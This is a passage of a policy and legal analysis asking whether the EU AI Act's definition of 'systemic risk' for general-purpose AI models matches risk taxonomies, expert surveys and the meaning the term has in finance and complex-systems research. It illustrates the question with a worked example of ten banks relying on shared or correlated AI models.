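The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had a longer list of systemic risks. It included privacy, environmental effects, the global divide in AI research, and market concentration with the single points of failure it creates. The 2026 edition was narrowed to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and its systemic chapter no longer has a section on single points of failure. The Code's drafters dropped the same item in March 2025, when they were also concentrating on frontier capabilities.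 That focus probably explains both omissions, since firms can depend on a model that is nowhere near the frontier.

The schemes place the Code's four compulsory risks as follows:

| Compulsory risk in the Code | Uuk and colleagues | Maham and Küspert | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | warfare | misuse | malicious use |
| Cyber offence | security | misuse | malicious use |
| Harmful manipulation | information, democracy | misuse | malicious use |
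| Loss of control | control | unreliability | malfunctions |

So on the narrower usage, none of the four is a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues describe them as largely "traditional AI safety concerns".

Much of this disagreement is about wording. EU law and Uuk and colleagues call a risk systemic because its effects are large, whereas the other two schemes use the word for harms that come from mass adoption. Under those two schemes, an attack with an engineered virus that devastated a continent would count as misuse. The groups also overlap, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Manipulative content is misuse when it is used in a single scam, but in large volumes it could also erode public trust in information. The choice of word matters in practice, because someone who knows the term from the safety report would expect a "systemic risk" assessment to be about job losses and over-reliance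 on AI. The Code does not require companies to examine either in depth.

### A database of lists

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects existing lists of AI risks. Slattery and Uuk helped write both the repository and the 2024 taxonomy. The repository contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Its first version, from August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

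The team classifies the risks by cause and by subject. It sorts causes by whether a human or an AI brings about the harm, whether they do so on purpose, and whether this happens before or after deployment. It divides subjects into seven domains with 24 subdomains, such as "environmental harm" and "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", but none is called "systemic". Most categories in the 2024 taxonomy have counterparts in the repository, spread across its domains.

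The taxonomy and the repository also draw the line between a risk and its source differently. Opaque models and races between AI developers are sources of risk in the taxonomy but risks in the repository. Both list governance failure as a risk, so Uuk and colleagues were at least following common practice there.

Slattery and colleagues think that having so many overlapping lists is itself harmful, because people use one name for different risks and different names for the same risk. Their example is "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. The term "systemic risk" is also used for different risks.

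The subdomain closest to a chain of failures is "multi-agent risks", which covers harms from interactions between AI systems, including cascading failures. Only 7 per cent of the 74 frameworks, or about five, mention it. This figure measures researchers' attention, not how likely such failures are, but it suggests that a taxonomy based on existing literature will contain little about them.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) groups risks by how AI agents affect one another, for instance by communicating, forming coalitions or drawing on shared resources. It also includes "meta-risks", which do no damage alone but combine simple risks into complex ones. *Expert Assessment* (2025) similarly separates AI's direct environmental effects, such as electricity consumption, from systemic environmental risks, which must come from AI's integration into the economy and infrastructure and spread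 through feedback loops. By that standard, energy-intensive computing, the only plainly environmental source of risk in the 2024 taxonomy, is not systemic.

The repository is already used in testing models against the Code. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) uses it to connect 19 public benchmarks to the four compulsory risks. The paper matches each benchmark to a specific harm, and then each harm to a legal category, because the legal categories are too broad for any one test to cover.

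### What experts said about mitigation and priorities

In late 2024, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues published *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a survey of experts on what providers should do about systemic risks. Of the 303 experts they approached, 76 replied and rated 27 measures against four groups of risk taken from the AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious threats to public health and safety, and harmful bias and discrimination.

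Three measures had the most agreement among the experts that they would be effective. Depending on the group of risk, 70 to 91 per cent agreed on reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, 70 to 86 per cent on risk assessments before release, and 62 to 87 per cent on outside audits before release. At least 91 per cent considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

The experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions are generous and exclude most of the ways audits fail. Only 8 per cent of the respondents worked in industry, less than half of industry's share among those approached, so the people who would have to implement the measures had little input.

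The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because the Act and the final Code require some form of all three leading measures, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* catalogues more than 2,200 others. But its four groups of risks show how unsettled the list of systemic risks still was in 2024. Two of them, democratic processes and discrimination, are not compulsory risks in the final Code. Loss of control, which is compulsory, was not among the four, even though AI safety specialists were the largest group of respondents.

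Unlike the taxonomy and the survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranked the risks, by asking experts how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. The experts put the probability above 10 per cent for 18 of them if things went on as usual. With pragmatic mitigation, five stayed above that level: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

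A financial loss of $100 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, was enough to count as a catastrophe. The percentages are therefore less alarming than they sound, and the ranking of the risks is more useful than the percentages themselves. A provider can drop any of the last three of the five risks under the Code's open route.

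## Does the legal term match what systemic risk means in finance and complex-systems research?

Economists and bank regulators were using the term "systemic risk" long before the AI Act, but they never settled on one meaning. The Atlanta Fed's *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009) points out that the term came out of policy debates and that people often use it without a precise definition. The legal term is therefore closer to some scientific meanings than to others.

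### Contagion, common exposure and feedback

One of the most cited definitions comes from Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*: the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". In the literature on banking they found three accounts of how such a breakdown happens:

- Big shock: one event damages most of the economy at nearly the same time. This account leaves open how the damage travels.
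- Chain reaction: Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B. The loss exceeds B's capital, so B defaults on its debt to Bank C, and so on.
- Common shock: one bank fails, and investors pull their money out of other banks with similar investments until they can tell which are sound.

Chain reactions are the best-known mechanism but, according to Kaufman and Scott's evidence, they happen less often than common shocks. A chain stops at the first bank with enough capital to absorb its loss. When Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it. The government protected them all. Congressional staff calculated that, without this protection, a loss of 10 cents on the dollar would have made none of them insolvent, while a loss of 60 cents, more than ten times the actual figure, would have made 27 insolvent.

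Kaufman and Scott, writing before the 2008 financial crisis, conclude that trouble spreads almost exclusively to banks with similar investments that face the same shock. The International Risk Governance Center's *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018) treat the 2008 crisis as a case of contagion, but even that crisis began with a shared exposure to American house prices.

Feedback can make either kind of spread worse. *Systemic Risk* (Schwarcz, 2008) gives the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly failed in 1998. The US Federal Reserve feared that if the fund defaulted, its trading partners would rush to sell. Their sales would push prices down, deepen losses and force more sales. The Federal Reserve therefore brokered a settlement of the fund's debts. Schwarcz defines systemic risk as the danger that a shock sets off a chain of failures or heavy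 losses and so makes capital more expensive or harder to get. He excludes ordinary market downturns and warns against using the term as a "political label for any large financial failure or downturn".

EU financial law has a looser definition that does not require contagion. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the financial system as a whole, currently defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy and the internal market. The AI Act's definition also requires an effect on the market, but it ties the risk to a model's capabilities instead of disruption in a system.

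Outside finance, researchers apply the idea to ecosystems, infrastructure and the climate. In *Systemic Risks*, Lucas, Renn and colleagues (2018) regard feedback as a crucial mechanism, in which individual actions past a tipping point reinforce one another until the pattern of the whole system breaks down. One of the IRGC's examples is the Aral Sea. It had shrunk to a tenth of its size by 2007 after irrigation projects diverted its rivers, and removing the cause did not bring the old ecosystem back.

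The IRGC contrasts systemic risks with "conventional" ones such as car accidents, salmonella and obesity. These harm enormous numbers of people, but they follow familiar patterns and can be managed with standard rules. A risk is therefore not systemic just because it causes a lot of harm in total.

The IRGC counts pandemics and cyber-security among systemic risks, so two of the Code's four compulsory risks fit the term better than the narrower academic schemes suggest. An engineered epidemic would spread through travel, and an attack on a power grid would disable the hospitals and water pumps that depend on it. But the Code's definitions of these risks focus on what a model lets an attacker do, and much less on the connections that would turn an attack into a wider breakdown.

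### How regulators pick out the banks that matter

Bank regulators have a score for systemic importance. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, part of the international standards for banking, gives five categories a weight of 20 per cent each:

- size: the bank's total exposures
- cross-border activity: its claims and debts outside its home country
- interconnectedness: its dealings with other financial institutions, and the securities it has issued
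- substitutability: how hard its services, such as payments, would be to replace
- complexity: its derivatives, hard-to-value assets and trading securities

For each indicator, a bank's score is its share of the total for all banks in the sample, in hundredths of a per cent. A bank with 3 per cent of all exposures scores 300 for size. If it also scores 200 for cross-border activity, 250 for interconnectedness, 150 for substitutability and 100 for complexity, its average is 200. That is above the cutoff of 130, so the bank must be able to absorb larger losses than an ordinary bank.

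The score measures how much damage the bank's failure would do. The Basel Committee deliberately leaves out how likely the failure is, and the score doesn't consider how good the bank is at banking. The AI Act starts from a model's capabilities, or from training compute as a proxy for them. It comes closest to the Basel categories in Annex XIII, which includes the numbers of end-users and business customers, but these matter only when the Commission itself designates a model. The annex has no criterion for substitutability, though a hospital that can switch models in an afternoon is in much less danger than one that needs a year.

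The comparison weakens one objection critics make to the Act, that its definition shifts as the most advanced models improve. The Basel score is also relative, since a bank's score falls if its rivals grow faster. Regulators can evidently work with a shifting category when it tracks the damage they are worried about.

### Ten banks and one model

A made-up example shows why dependence matters. Ten banks each use an AI model to approve payments, and each bank faces a 1 per cent chance that its model will fail badly in a given year. The banks can use ten independent models or share one.

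| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks hit | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one bank is hit | 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Chance that all ten are hit together | 0.01^10 = 10^-20 | 1 per cent |

An economy can cope far more easily with one bank that cannot process payments than with ten at once. Average harm is the same with or without a shared model, and the shared model looks better by number of incidents because trouble is only about a tenth as frequent.

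Using separate models makes simultaneous failure less likely only to the extent that their failures have different causes. Suppose the ten models come from different companies, but a tenth of each model's 1 per cent risk of failure comes from a shared flaw in training data. The chance that all ten fail together is then about 0.1 per cent, or 10^17 times what it would be if their failures were fully independent.

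The shared model easily meets two of the conditions in Article 3(65), because its flaw reaches ten banks down the value chain, and ten banks unable to process payments would surely affect the Union market. As with economic dependence on one provider, the harder condition to meet is that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The danger comes from how many banks chose the same model, and a frontier model that failed half as often would be safer. The Commission could reply that banks entrust more important work to more capable models, which makes each failure worse. That is plausible, but it would make the classification of the risk depend on how banks behave.

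The ten models with a common flaw are even harder to fit into the Act's definition. Each provider assesses its own model and cannot easily see that its competitors' models have the same weakness. The value chain also doesn't cover what follows if banks that cannot pay cause other banks to fail, including banks that never used AI for payments. Under the regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board, all of this would count as a risk of disruption in the financial system, however capable the models were. The board can issue warnings and recommendations about such a risk, but the AI Act's duties for model providers still depend on the Act's definition.

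We also can't expect the banks to solve the problem themselves. Schwarcz compares systemic risk to the overgrazing of a common pasture, because each firm gains from taking a risk whose losses fall partly on others. Each of the ten banks may choose the best model available, but none bears all the losses that can result from their choosing the same one.

### The framework of Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh

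Hacker and colleagues want the law to take account of this kind of dependence. They derive four criteria from definitions in finance, complexity science and nuclear safety: the scale and scope of the harm, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complexity, including the connections that let failures cascade.

They also distinguish four levels at which a systemic risk can arise:

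- single model: many organisations rely on one model, and its errors appear everywhere at once
- multiple models: different models fail together, for instance because they learned from similar data
- model and platform: a platform amplifies a model's output, as when xAI's Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent at scale on X
- model and institution: a model becomes part of how an institution works, such as a policing system that builds old bias into decisions about where to send officers

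The levels are probably the more useful half of the framework, because they show where to look for risk. They distinguish the shared model in the ten-bank example from a flaw common to ten different models. The AI Act has no good way of handling the second case.

The paper tests its criteria by checking whether each of three harms is a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and its own framework. The Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It lists four groups of risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to public debate, elections and security, and harm to health, minors and victims of gender-based violence.

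| Harm | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Hacker and colleagues' framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | yes, by name | yes, though the evidence is mixed | yes |
| Hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) | yes, if a very large platform or search engine uses the model | doubtful | yes, if widespread |
| Environmental harm | yes, through its effects on health and rights | yes | yes |

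The AI Act column is less consistent than it looks. The studies the paper cites on discrimination have mixed findings on whether larger models are more biased. Some training methods reduce explicit bias, while implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. The paper therefore relies on the most advanced models being more widely used and more trusted. But wide use is a form of reach, which older models can also have.

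The same argument would cover hallucinations, since people are more likely to believe a fluent model's mistakes. But the paper describes at best a "narrow road" to recognising them as a systemic risk, because better models hallucinate less. It cites a study that found hallucination rates of 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29 per cent for GPT-4, both now very old models. If wider use and greater trust are enough to make discrimination a systemic risk, it is hard to see why they are not enough for hallucinations.

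Environmental harm is the easiest of the three to connect with advanced models, because energy use typically rises with model size. But the harm comes from the electricity used to build and run a model, and it is hard to call this a risk specific to the model's capabilities. Article 3(65) also requires that the harm can spread down the value chain, and the paper does not explain how environmental damage would do so.

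All three harms pass the framework's test. The framework excludes isolated cases, such as ChatGPT's false statement linking a Norwegian man to child murder. But it is hard to think of a large harm that it would exclude, because it does not specify how many criteria a risk must meet, or how fully. AI contributes to climate change, which is a systemic risk, but so do aviation and cement. If a contribution is enough, most heavy industries are systemic risks. Even obesity, which the IRGC classes as a conventional risk, would meet the criteria of scale, collective burden and lasting harm fairly well. Schwarcz's warning about political labels seems to apply here.

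A stricter definition would require interconnection. A biased hiring model would then count as a systemic risk if so many employers used it that a rejected applicant had nowhere else to apply. Hallucinations would count if false output got into the sources that people and other models rely on. AI's electricity use would mostly not count, except where data centres endangered a power grid that others depend on.

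### Is the Digital Services Act any closer?

Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act. One advantage is that it uses the number of users to decide which companies have duties and deals with the risks separately, so an ageing platform stays covered for as long as enough people use it. But it contains no general definition of systemic risk, and a harm can be on its list without threatening the breakdown of any system. The Digital Services Act suits widely used services better than the AI Act does, but its concept of systemic risk is not much closer to Kaufman and Scott's.

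The AI Act and the Digital Services Act both apply when a platform builds in an AI model, as Microsoft did with Bing. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a very large platform that manages its risks under the Digital Services Act has also met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks appear that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this presumption only if the platform also studies how the model and the platform make each other's risks worse. A search engine, for example, would have to examine how its reach turns a model's mistakes into widespread false beliefs, which a test of the model alone would miss.

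### Who decides what counts?

Some of the academic criticism is older than the legal term. In *The European Union's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires objected that the Commission's 2021 proposal, which graded uses of AI by risk, left systemic risk in finance out of its idea of "high risk". They added that neither existing nor planned rules on financial stability filled the gap. The final Act has a category called systemic risk, but the ten banks fit into it only awkwardly, so the objection still applies.

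Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, counts linking systemic risk to highly capable models among the difficulties of the December 2023 political agreement. According to Hacker and colleagues, Kutterer regards the new label more as precaution under uncertainty than as a response to any identified threat to a system's stability. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act institutionalises this uncertainty by making systemic risk a flexible legal category.

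A flexible legal category gives power to whoever applies it. Andrea Palumbo, whose work Hacker and colleagues summarise, raises a constitutional concern about how much political discretion the AI Act and the Digital Services Act delegate, and to whom. Financial stability authorities have more explicit mandates and indicators. Michele Loi, Matteo Fabbri and Andrea Ferrario, also summarised there, describe a "convergence problem" in which computer scientists, engineers and lawyers can model the same systemic risk in legitimate but incompatible ways, and regulators and platforms have no principled way to choose between them.

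Finance does not have a clear definition of systemic risk either. Hacker and colleagues credit financial regulation with "precise technical definitions", but Kaufman and Scott call the meaning ambiguous, and six years later *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* still called it "vague and amorphous". Bank regulators do agree on what to measure, so two supervisors who disagree about what systemic risk is can still calculate the same Basel score.

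### The case for the Act's approach

A legislature may define its terms as it likes, so a mismatch with the scientific sense of "systemic risk" is not a legal defect. A court will apply Article 3(65) whether or not economists recognise its definition, and the regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board likewise defines the term only for its own purposes. The mismatch can still mislead people into assuming that a company that has assessed its model's "systemic risks" has checked for shared dependence.

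Another advantage of the compute threshold is that a company can apply it before training, when nobody knows how many banks will come to rely on the model. A measure of dependence can also give a clear line, as Basel's cutoff of 130 does, but the Basel score uses figures from banks that are already large. A similar score for AI models would identify a dangerous dependence only after it had formed. That would be too late if the concern is a model that helps someone build a weapon within a week of its release. A law could use both methods, because they suit different dangers.

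Recital 110 and the Code both mention chain reactions, and the Code also covers interactions between models. Providers therefore have a reason to examine how failures might spread, but only for risks that are also specific to high-impact capabilities.

Other rules cover part of what the definition leaves out. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks such as hallucinations, and the Digital Services Act covers the largest platforms. But many ordinary chatbots fall outside the high-risk categories, and neither law's duties require anyone to check whether several banks depend on the same model. The European Systemic Risk Board could check this for banks, but not for hospitals or ministries, because its mandate covers only the financial system.
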